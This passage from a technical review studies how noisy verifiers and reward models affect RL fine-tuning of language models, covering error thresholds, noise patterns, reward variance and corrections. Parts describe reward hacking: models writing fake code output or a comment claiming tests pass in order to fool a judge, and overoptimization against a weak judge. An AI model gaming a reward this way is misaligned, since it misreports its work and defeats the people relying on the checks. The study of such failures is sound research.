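- If J is 0, the average update is zero and p only drifts at random.
- If J is below 0, p rises towards 1 and the model unlearns what it could do.

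A model that never produces a right answer has p = 1 and stays there whatever the verifier does.

For any positive J, the model reaches the same final accuracy as it would with a perfect verifier, and noise changes only how fast it learns. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". They estimate that a run with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a run without noise.

That estimate holds for a prompt the model solves half the time, but the delay grows as the model's mistakes become rarer, because the verifier's errors also keep σ from shrinking. With 25% flips (J = 0.5), the equation gives half the clean speed at p = 0.5, a third at p = 0.1 and about a ninth at p = 0.01. In the long run, the model's remaining error shrinks as 1/t if the verifier makes any false negatives, and as 1/t² if it makes none. A noisy run could therefore appear to have levelled off below the clean run at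 any practical stopping point, even if it would eventually reach the same accuracy.

Rad and colleagues also analyse a fuller version in which a prompt has several right and several wrong solution methods. When J is positive, the right method that was most common at the start gradually replaces the other right ones, whether the rewards are noisy or clean. Ordinary accuracy can therefore rise while the model's answers become less varied, which matters for measures such as pass@k that give credit for variety.

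### What the equation assumes

The equation describes average updates, as if each group contained a very large number of rollouts. Real groups have perhaps 8 or 16, and the random variation in an update shrinks only with the square root of that number. When J is small, this variation can be much larger than the average update. It can also make the "drift" at J = 0 harmful, since a random walk through billions of parameters can easily damage a working model. The equation doesn't predict the collapse that Lv and colleagues saw in Llama-3.1-8B at 30% flips, because J was still 0.4.

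Errors must also depend only on whether the answer is right. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, with random false positives or random false negatives at rates of 20% and 50%. Moderate levels mostly delayed learning without much effect on the final score. Gupta and Joshi note one exception, a lower final score for OLMo with 50% false negatives.

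When the verifier instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with made-up output, and its accuracy fell to almost nothing. Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse in this way even if the false positive rate is very low at the start. J is measured on the model's current answers, so it can change as training changes those answers. If the errors are random, their rates stay fixed, and a J measured at the start remains valid.

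PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit how much a single batch can change the probability of a token. Clipping can matter a good deal in practice, but Rad and colleagues also assume steps so small that it hardly does. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments without clipping in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points.

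The claim about end points also depends on leaving out the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, p settles where the push from the reward balances the pull back towards the start. Noise weakens the push and leaves the pull unchanged, so the model settles at a lower accuracy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that longer training does not remove this loss of accuracy, although the model still ends up better than it began.

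How much noise lowers the final success rate depends on the weight of the penalty. For a prompt that the model initially solves 20% of the time, the formula in *Noise-corrected GRPO* with a weight of 0.1 gives a final success rate of almost 100% with clean rewards and about 94% with 40% of rewards flipped. With a weight of 1, the rates are 68% and 27%. Rad and colleagues reach the same general conclusion in their own analysis of the penalty. However, they left it out of their experiments, as did Lv and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues, so all three sets of results come from the setting most favourable to the claim that noise affects how fast a model learns but not its final success rate.

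### A 3B model on coding problems

To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, groups of eight rollouts and two passes through the data, or 1,410 steps. Unit tests supplied the correct verdicts, and the researchers flipped them at random, independently for each rollout. They repeated each setting with five random seeds and measured pass@1 on 594 held-out problems without flipping any verdicts. Before training, the model's pass@1 was about 12.8%.

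| J | FPR | FNR | pass@1 after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The runs with positive J improved, the one with negative J got worse, and with J = 0 almost nothing changed. This is good evidence that the answer to the weaker reading of the report's question is yes. A 3B model improved even when the verifier rejected 70% of its right answers.

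When training stopped, the model had made just under three-quarters of the clean run's gain with J = 0.7, and 40% or less with J = 0.3. These losses might disappear with longer training, as the theory implies, but the runs were stopped while still improving, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended. Their experiment therefore supports the threshold at J = 0 much better than the claim that noise doesn't change final accuracy.

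The two runs with J = 0.3 differ because runs with the same J can have different values of σ. Rad and colleagues link the difference to the long-run rates of 1/t and 1/t², but by those rates the run without false negatives should have improved faster, and it did worse. The values of σ early in training explain the difference better. If 87% of answers are wrong, a verifier that accepts 70% of them rewards most rollouts, and σ is about 0.44. A verifier that accepts no wrong answers and rejects 70% of right ones rewards only about 4% of rollouts, and σ is about 0.19. J/σ is then more than twice as large in the run with false negatives, so the equation predicts faster learning in that run at the accuracies this model reached.

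A smaller model shows a similar difference at much lower error rates. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports GRPO runs on a 1.5B model, averaged over three seeds and six benchmarks. Accuracy was 48.4% with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives, and 46.8% with 10% false positives, although J is 0.9 in both noisy cases.

The collapse at J = −0.1 was also faster than the equation predicts. Because J was so close to zero, the model should have got worse several times more slowly than it improved in the better of the J = 0.3 runs, but it lost nearly all its ability in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suspect that the responses grew longer as the model declined. Responses that exceeded the length limit received a reward of 0, right or wrong, so longer responses would have added false negatives and pushed J further down.

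### Flipping a whole group or a single rollout

Two verifiers can have the same J and still differ in which errors occur together. Plesner and colleagues studied this on the MBPP exercises, which have three unit tests each. The reward for a program is the share of tests it passes. With 16 rollouts per prompt, each group produces a grid of 48 passes and fails, and the researchers flipped the results in four patterns:

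- the entire grid at once
- one test, for every rollout in the group
- one rollout, on all its tests
- each cell of the grid separately

Flipping the entire grid has a simple effect. Every reward r becomes 1 − r, which reverses the order of the rollouts and leaves the spread unchanged, so the advantages A become −A. If the chance of a flip is f, the average advantage is

$$(1-f)A + f(-A) = (1-2f)A$$

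At f = 0.4, this leaves 20% of the clean signal. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the right answer's advantage is +1.73 in 60% of cases and −1.73 in the other 40%, for an average of about +0.35. Each step in these runs drew 48 prompts, so at this flip rate about 29 would push the model in the right direction and 19 in the wrong one. The net effect of one step is small, but it adds up over hundreds of steps.

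A whole-group flip also does nothing to a group whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, since the rewards stay equal.

Flipping the rewards of single rollouts gives the same average reward for each answer, but it changes the order within the group. If all 16 rollouts are right and each has a 10% chance of a flip, there is an 81% chance that at least one flips. If exactly one does, that correct answer receives an advantage of −3.87, while the others get +0.26. Without the flip, the group would have had no effect on the model. The penalty is large because GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is small when nearly all the rewards agree.

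The same division weakens the signal in groups that contain a mistake. With 15 right answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer has an advantage of −3.87 under clean rewards. At a 10% flip rate, its average advantage is −3.10 if flips apply to the whole group and −2.28 if they apply to single rollouts. When the group is evenly split between right and wrong answers, the two patterns give almost the same average. Single-rollout flips should therefore do more damage than whole-group flips on prompts the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

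### Qwen3 8B on short Python exercises

Plesner and colleagues ran the best-replicated test of whole-group flips. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems in 37 runs at nine flip rates, from 0% to 50%, and tested it on 90 other problems with unflipped unit tests. The table gives the average score at two fixed points late in training for seven of the rates. A score of 1 means that every program passes every test. The model scored 0.487 before training.

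| Flip rate | Runs | Late score | Difference from clean, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

With up to 20% random error in the reward, the noisy runs finished within a point of the clean ones, but the intervals include losses of about 3 to 4 points. The intervals also reflect only the variation between seeds on the same 90 problems, so results on new problems could vary more. At 40% error, the loss was clear. At 50%, the runs differed so much that the average means little.

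These losses are surprisingly small compared with the 3B model's. At a 30% flip rate, where J is 0.4, Qwen3 8B still made about 95% of the clean gain, whereas Qwen2.5-3B made at most 40% at J = 0.3. Longer training probably explains much of the difference. With 48 prompts per step, 260 steps covered the 374 training problems about 33 times, compared with two passes in the runs by Rad and colleagues. The clean Qwen3 8B runs had largely stopped improving by the end, so slower runs had time to catch up. That fits "rate, not fate", although the models, problems and noise patterns also differed.

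The many passes also helped because Plesner and colleagues redrew the random flips each time a problem came up, so a problem scored wrongly on one pass would usually be scored correctly on the next. They state that their experiments do not model persistent errors, such as those of a faulty unit test.

The measured damage also depends on the metric. At a 40% flip rate, the best pass@1 fell from 0.814 to 0.756, counting only programs that pass all three tests. The best pass@16 was 0.894 with or without the noise, so the model could still solve as many problems in 16 tries but was less likely to solve one on a single try.

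Plesner and colleagues ran fewer tests on other models. Qwen3 4B reached a best score of 0.804 at a 40% flip rate, close to the 8B model's 0.817. This is weak evidence about whether the smaller model tolerates noise better or worse, because the two sets of runs had different numbers of seeds and different chances to record a high score. Llama 3.1 8B, which had collapsed in mathematics at 30% flips, peaked at 0.651 with 10% whole-group flips and 0.658 with clean rewards, and its scores later fell in both cases.

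### Four noise patterns at the same rate

At a 10% flip rate, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, which come from different model families, both mostly did better when errors affected the whole group. The table gives scores at the last common checkpoint, with the number of runs in brackets.

| Noise pattern at 10% | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| Whole grid | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
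| One test, all rollouts | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| One rollout, all tests | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| Each cell separately | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

For Qwen3 8B, flips on single rollouts or single cells lower the score by 2 to 3 points, while flips shared by the group barely change it. This difference is in the direction expected from the calculation for a model that solves most of its problems and so produces many lopsided groups. GLM4 9B shows a similar split, but three of the four patterns have only one run each, so their exact order could easily be due to chance.

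These results conflict with the reason Lv and colleagues gave for flipping rewards for whole questions instead of single outputs. They argued that if some of a model's correct outputs go unrewarded, the rewards only become sparser. This argument omits wrong outputs that gain a reward, and they reported no runs with single-output flips.

Still, they may have been right about their own training method. They used PPO, which does not divide the advantage by the spread of the group's rewards. If its critic predicts a reward of 0.9 for a problem the model nearly always solves, a right answer that loses its reward gets an advantage of roughly −0.9. An ordinary advantage on an evenly split problem would be about 0.5 in either direction, so the penalty is less than twice the ordinary size. In GRPO, the penalty of −3.87 is nearly four times the ordinary size. Independent errors also average out faster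 than errors that hit every rollout for a question together. Single-output flips could well be the milder kind of error under PPO but the more harmful kind under GRPO. A direct test would run both patterns under both algorithms, which neither study did.

Differences between the tasks could matter too. Lv and colleagues gave a single right-or-wrong reward for a mathematics answer, while MBPP programs can earn partial credit, and the model in the mathematics runs seldom saw a question twice. Not all GRPO results favour whole-group noise, either. Egashira and colleagues applied random errors to single rollouts, and at moderate rates these mostly just delayed learning, as Lv and colleagues would have expected. Most of the MBPP comparisons used one or two seeds, so a gap of 2 or 3 points could be a lasting loss or a delay that longer training would remove.

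### How much of the gain is formatting?

Plesner and colleagues added noise to the MBPP reward by flipping test results, but they always gave −0.25 to any response without a properly marked block of Python code. The model could therefore learn to produce a code block at any noise level. Producing one was probably difficult at first, since many early responses ran out of space before they finished. At a 50% flip rate, where the test results carry no information on average, the model's best score still averaged 0.599, which was 11 points above its starting score.

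Another set of runs suggests that formatting may account for much more. For each group, Plesner and colleagues randomly and independently decided whether to turn all passes into fails and whether to turn all fails into passes. If only one of these happens, every program in the group gets the same test score, so rewards differ only between responses with a code block and those without one. With both probabilities at 50%, J is 0, yet Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.781, compared with an average best of 0.900 for the clean runs.

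On those figures, a reward that gave no information, on average, about which programs were correct still produced about 70% of the improvement from 0.487 to 0.900. Formatting may not explain all of this gain, since Qwen models sometimes improve under random rewards for other reasons. The 0.781 figure is also a peak from a single seed, so it is only a rough guide.

If that estimate is even roughly right, about 12 points of the gain depended on accurate test results, and the noise did more damage to learning about correctness than the headline scores reflect. Whole-group flips lowered the best score by 2 points at a 30% flip rate and by about 8 at 40%, which would be a sixth and more than two-thirds of those 12 points. A run that rewarded only the code block and ignored the tests would show how much of the original 41-point gain came from better problem solving.

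## Which properties of a reward model matter besides its accuracy?

False positive and false negative rates describe a verifier that outputs yes or no. Most reward models output a score instead, and two that rank answers equally well can train a small model very differently. The result depends on how far apart the scores are and whether the small model can learn to produce bad answers that score well. Statistical calibration matters much less under GRPO.

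### Accuracy, spread, calibration and exploitability

"A better reward model" can mean any of four things:

- Ranking accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score.
- Spread is how far apart the scores are for answers to the same prompt, usually measured as a variance.
- Statistical calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are good.
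- Exploitability is how easily training can find bad answers with high scores.

Suppose one reward model gives three answers, from worst to best, scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52. Both rank the answers perfectly. Subtracting the mean leaves −0.4, 0 and +0.4 for the first model and −0.02, 0 and +0.02 for the second, so without further processing the second model produces an update 20 times smaller. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation, which is 20 times smaller for the second model, so both sets of advantages become −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

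The division mostly removes the difference, but it scales accidental differences between scores along with useful ones. If irrelevant details such as wording move each score by about 0.02, they hardly affect the first ranking but often reverse the second, and GRPO enlarges the reversed differences to full size.

A reward model can be calibrated without being useful for training. If half of all answers are good, a reward model that scores every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but gives no training signal, because every advantage is zero. A reward model whose scores depend only on how hard the question is could be just as useless. It might give 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.2 to every answer to a hard one. These scores are calibrated if 90% and 20% of those answers are good, but they are identical within each group, so the advantages are again zero. Conversely, halving all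 the scores of a calibrated reward model ruins its calibration but does not change GRPO's advantages.

Calibration matters when a program compares a score with a fixed threshold. The phrase bonus that Lv and colleagues used applies only to scores below 0.5, so a reward model that scores everything too low would make more answers eligible. The bonus can also make the scores less calibrated. If 42% of the answers scored 0.42 are good, raising some of them to 0.445 because of their phrases means the scores no longer match the share of good answers.

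### The accuracy paradox

Researchers noticed the limits of accuracy before they had a theory to explain them. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three of Google's older T5 models, with roughly 60 million to 770 million parameters, to write long answers to factual questions. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model using a reward model learned from people's judgements.) They ran PPO with reward models saved at many stages of training, whose accuracies ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality, 49% to 69% for relevance and 44% to 70% for completeness. At all three sizes, moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models.

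Chen and colleagues suspect that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting. They also found that, for relevance, the most successful reward model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one. For factuality, it gave less variable rewards, so variability doesn't explain the whole pattern.

The paradox may be partly an artefact of how the results were scored and selected. The final scores came from separate reward models that were only 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best ones used in training. The researchers also picked the top results from many combinations of reward model and training length. Since only one reward model can be the most accurate, the top result would usually come from a different one even if accuracy made no difference. Lv and colleagues found the opposite pattern on open-ended requests, where their most accurate reward model beat the least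 accurate by 25 points.

### Why a narrow spread slows learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, supplied a theory. Their central quantity is the reward variance, V, which is the variance of the scores over the answers the model is likely to write to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. They proved that the time T needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount satisfies

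$$T \ge C \cdot V^{-1/3}$$

where C depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. This holds whether one measures the improvement by the reward model's scores or by true quality, and however accurate the reward model is.

Because of how a language model produces probabilities, a small change in its parameters hardly changes the average score when all its likely answers get nearly the same score. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, is therefore close to zero. Razin and colleagues show that the gradient can't grow quickly either, so the average score barely improves for a long time. A narrow spread of scores thus guarantees slow learning, though learning can also be slow when the spread is wide.

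They derived two further results for a simplified language model that has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. One is that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. For example, a reward model might give one excellent answer a very high score and rank all the others in the wrong order. It would be wrong about nearly every pair of answers, but training would soon make the excellent answer common, provided the language model already writes it occasionally.

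The best reward model also depends on the model being trained. A reward model that rewards only one excellent answer helps only if the model being trained sometimes produces that answer. A weak model might therefore learn nothing from a reward model that makes fine distinctions between expert answers.

### Tests on models of 1B to 3B

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of requests with rated answers. They treated the scores of an existing high-quality reward model as the true reward. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's answers and UltraFeedback's. They made a sixth, with perfect accuracy but little spread, by dividing the true reward by 1,000 on half of the prompts. All scores in the table are on a common scale.

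| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, little spread | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with little spread raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model did better than the true reward, which has a smaller spread than any of the five reward models. With longer training, the gains from the learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

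Across the six reward models, the gain in true quality after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, because the researchers deliberately gave the most accurate reward model the lowest variance. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

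The results for Pythia-1B are less clear. The correlation with variance fell to 0.41, and to 0.26 when the model had been fine-tuned differently beforehand. With only six data points, a correlation below about 0.81 could easily be chance. The correlation with the combined measure was 0.89 in one of these experiments and 0.29 in the other.

These runs used RLOO. Like GRPO, it compares answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation of their rewards. Dividing a prompt's rewards by 1,000 would have almost no effect under GRPO, so the clearest demonstration of the theory doesn't directly apply to it. Razin and colleagues also used GRPO to compare four public reward models. The table lists the gain in true quality for each, along with its score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models.

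| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Pythia-1B with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 | 0.067 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 | 0.080 |

With RLOO, the best reward model was different for each of the three 1B models, which is consistent with the theory, although Pythia's top two were nearly tied. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was best for only one of the three. But for three models of about 3B, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the highest average gain in all three cases, once by a negligible margin.

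Higher score variance did not lead to a larger gain when Pythia-1B was trained with GRPO. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance of the four reward models but produced the largest gain. This is less surprising given that the researchers sampled only two answers per prompt. In a group of two, standardization turns any difference in scores, large or small, into the same pair of opposite advantages. Accuracy doesn't explain the result either. GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B both ranked 70.0% of Pythia's answer pairs correctly, but GRM-Gemma-2-2B produced twice the gain.

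All of this concerns how well models answer open-ended requests, as scored by another reward model. None of it measures reasoning.

### How a judge's reward can rise while quality falls

RM-Gemma-2B had the widest spread for every model in the table, and its scores rose the most during training. Llama-3.2-1B's score from that reward model rose by 0.898, but its true quality rose by only 0.274. Researchers call it overoptimization when the score keeps rising but true quality starts to fall.

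A toy calculation shows how this can happen with a judge that looks accurate at the start. Suppose 50% of a model's programs are correct, 49% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong but contain a trick, such as a comment stating that all tests pass. The judge accepts 90% of the correct programs, 10% of the plainly wrong ones, and every program with the trick. In each round, training multiplies the share of each kind by e to the power of its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

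| Round | Sound | Plainly wrong | Wrong with trick | Judge's average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 95% | 2% | 3% | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 11% | 0% | 89% | 0.99 | −0.10 |

Early on, training mainly replaces plainly wrong programs with sound ones, and quality rises along with the reward. Once few plainly wrong programs are left, training favors the trick, which earns 1, over sound programs, which earn 0.9 on average. The share of sound programs peaks at about 96% near round 7, exactly when J falls below 0. Although the judge never changes, its false positive rate rises because training changes which wrong answers the model writes.

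Plesner and colleagues saw a similar divergence when they trained Qwen3 8B using a language model to predict whether each unit test would pass, instead of running the tests. With a 30B judge, Qwen3 8B's score on real tests peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 when it was trained on real tests. With a 4B judge, its score peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and ended at 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. They did one run per judge.

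Both judges recognized more than 90% of the true passes, so false negatives were not the main problem. The 4B judge's F1 score ranged from about 0.72 to 0.85. The low end implies a precision of around 60%, meaning about two-fifths of the answers it passed should have failed. This judge had some real knowledge of the task, but its errors were systematic, and the model trained with it peaked at 0.704, below the 0.781 that the same model reached when random errors made the reward uninformative about correctness.

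The cause is uncertain. Plesner and colleagues compare the judge's reward on training problems with real test results on other problems, and they don't identify a trick that the model learned. Each judge graded only the answers of the model it was training, which makes the judges' precision hard to compare. A judge with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 5% has a precision of 98% when 90% of answers are right but only 83% when half are. Low precision can therefore result from poor training as well as cause it. The surviving records don't show exactly how the training runs with a judge rewarded answers that contained no code, so the comparison with 0.781 is rough.

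### Rechecking rejected answers

A small judge can work well on an easier task. TinyV, Xu and colleagues' verifier, has only 1.5B parameters, but it gets the reference answer and only has to decide whether the model's answer means the same thing. It runs when a rule-based verifier has rejected an answer, which adds about 6% overhead to training. The researchers fine-tuned it on 159,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with incorrect ones.

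In their runs on 7B models, about 20% of rollouts at each step were false negatives, meaning right answers that the rules rejected. By the end, nearly half of the training questions had produced at least one. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting.

| Model and test | Rules only | Rules with TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
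| Qwen2.5-7B, average of three other tests | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HardVerify-Math | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of three other tests | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's improvement was on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because rules have trouble checking the answers. Language models graded that test, while the rules graded the other three. The gain may therefore reflect better mathematics, or it may mean that the model trained with TinyV no longer had to avoid answer formats the rules couldn't read. The training questions also favoured TinyV, because the researchers selected ones known to produce false negatives.

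TinyV can only turn a rejection into an acceptance, so it can't remove false positives, and it adds one whenever it wrongly overturns a rejection. That risk is worth taking with rule-based mathematics checkers, whose acceptances are almost always right, but TinyV would not have helped the 4B judge.

### Correcting for known error rates

Instead of improving the verifier, one can adjust its rewards for the errors it is known to make. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose a "backward" correction, which replaces each reward r with

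$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 30%, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.3, or 0.6, so the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.5 and a reward of 0 to about −0.17. A right answer then earns an average of 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or 1, and a wrong answer earns an average of 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17, or 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But individual rewards vary more, because the gap between the two possible values grows from 1 to 1/J. At J = 0.1, one mistaken verdict changes the reward by 10.

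In GRPO, the correction cancels if the rates are the same for every rollout in a group. Subtracting the mean removes the FPR term, and for positive J the standard deviation of the corrected rewards is σ/J, so

$$\frac{\hat{r}_i - \bar{\hat{r}}}{\sigma / J} = \frac{(r_i - \bar{r})/J}{\sigma/J} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

This is the advantage GRPO would have computed without the correction. That holds even if the rates differ between questions, because GRPO standardizes each question's group separately. The correction has an effect only if the rates differ between rollouts in the same group or if J is negative. The first can happen if the verifier rejects decimals more often than fractions, for instance. If J is negative, the correction reverses the advantages.

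The correction also has an effect in algorithms that subtract the group mean but don't divide by σ, such as Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO. There it multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which restores the average gap between right and wrong answers to 1. This is most useful with a KL penalty, because it restores the reward's strength relative to the penalty. Without the penalty, the constant factor has little effect because the Adam optimizer, which many of these runs use, largely cancels it.

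Multiplying by 1/J after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, instead of before, wouldn't fully restore the clean signal. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and the verifier flips 20% of verdicts, the gap in average advantage between right and wrong answers is 1.37, compared with 3.33 for clean rewards. Multiplying by 1/J after the division raises the gap only to 2.28, because the noise has also increased the standard deviation.

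The correction in *Noise-corrected GRPO* gained up to 1.5 points on code with real reward models, less than the 6.7 reported for mathematics. With artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B trained with the correction did better than the same model trained on clean rewards. Undoing the noise shouldn't by itself produce that result. *Noise-corrected GRPO* suggests that the correction also acts as regularization, but chance or a change in the effective step size could also explain the result.

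Cai and colleagues report gains from both the backward correction and a forward correction, which reweights the updates instead of the rewards. With the forward correction, models learned faster and training was more stable under heavy noise. Cai and colleagues also used a small language model to recheck a rule-based verifier's rejections during training and estimate the verifier's current false negative rate. TinyV uses the same kind of recheck to overturn individual verdicts.

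Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates, which should have favoured it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong reference answers. Neither the correction nor four other modified algorithms consistently beat plain GRPO on the same data, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data. On database queries with real annotation errors, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on clean data, though these models were larger, with at least 32B parameters.

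The likely reason is that the verifier's error rates depend on whether a question's reference answer is right. When the reference is right, J is close to 1. When it is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer, and if 30% of the wrong answers happen to match the reference, J is −0.3. Over an equal mix of such questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the verifier rejects 50% of right answers and accepts 15% of wrong ones, which gives J = 0.35. A correction based on those averages can't reverse the harmful updates without also reversing the good ones. Doing better would require knowing which references are wrong, and anyone who knew that could remove them.

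More computation doesn't seem to substitute for better rewards. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes GRPO runs on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B and 1.5B, using grade-school word problems with artificial false positives and false negatives in the rewards. Sampling many more rollouts per prompt did not close the accuracy gap between noisy and clean training, even though extra samples should be best at averaging out artificial errors like these.

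## Why does the same noise hurt a weak model more than a strong one?

Whether a model is weak or strong depends on the problem. We can measure its strength on a given prompt by its success rate, s, the chance that one rollout is correct. In the learning equation of Rad and colleagues, s equals 1 − p. The same 3B model might have s = 0.5 on a school algebra problem and s = 0.001 on an olympiad one. When s is low, few groups contain a right answer, and even a fairly accurate verifier gives most of its rewards to wrong answers.

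### Too few right answers to reinforce

At s = 0, the model produces no correct answers to reinforce, however accurate the verifier is. At s = 0.01, all 16 rollouts in a group are wrong about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶), so only about one group in seven changes the model. *DRIFT* (2026), a training method that sorts problems by difficulty, applies the same arithmetic to groups of eight. For at least 80% of those groups to contain both right and wrong answers, s must be between about 0.18 and 0.82.

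In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a puzzle world in which they could count rare successes. They trained tiny models (1.3 million to 85 million parameters) on records of games in which a key usually opens a chest. In some games the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so after the key fails twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers varied how often the training games showed the switch from key to hammer, then ran a version of GRPO with accurate rewards.

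When the switch made up 1 in 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training even cut the small probability the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key still won most games and so kept earning rewards. The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups with at least one winning switch over the whole run. A run had an even chance of learning with about 35 such groups, a 10% chance with 10, and a 90% chance with 80. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it.

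A very low success rate therefore limits what a model can learn on a given budget, while s = 0 on every problem limits it at any budget. The figure of 35 changed with the puzzle models' learning rate, optimizer and size, so it is unlikely to hold for a 3B Qwen model.

### When most rewards go to wrong answers

False positives add a second difficulty. Among all the answers that the verifier rewards, the share that are right is

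$$\frac{s(1-\mathrm{FNR})}{s(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-s)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose both error rates are 10%, so J is 0.8 regardless of s. At s = 0.5, the verifier rewards 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones in every 100 rollouts, so 90% of its rewards go to right answers. At s = 0.01, 1,000 rollouts contain 10 right answers and 990 wrong ones. The verifier rewards 9 of the right answers and 99 of the wrong ones, so only 9 of its 108 rewards, or about 8%, go to right answers.

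*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that a non-negligible share of rewarded answers are wrong for each of three types of verifier. It proposes trusting a verifier's rejections more than its acceptances. That would suit a weak model, because in this example 99.9% of the rejected answers are wrong at s = 0.01.

The calculation may also help explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips in the mathematics runs of Lv and colleagues, while Qwen2.5-3B tolerated 40%. If their success rates in training matched published MATH scores, 20.5% for the previous Llama release and 42.6% for the Qwen model, then about 38% of the Llama model's rewards went to right answers, against 53% for the Qwen model, despite the Qwen model's higher flip rate. The comparison is rough because problems with answer format probably lowered the success rates at the start of those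 runs.

### How much slower learning becomes

Because J is still positive, these undeserved rewards slow learning without reversing it. In the learning equation, speed is proportional to J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing the speed with clean rewards by the speed with noisy ones gives

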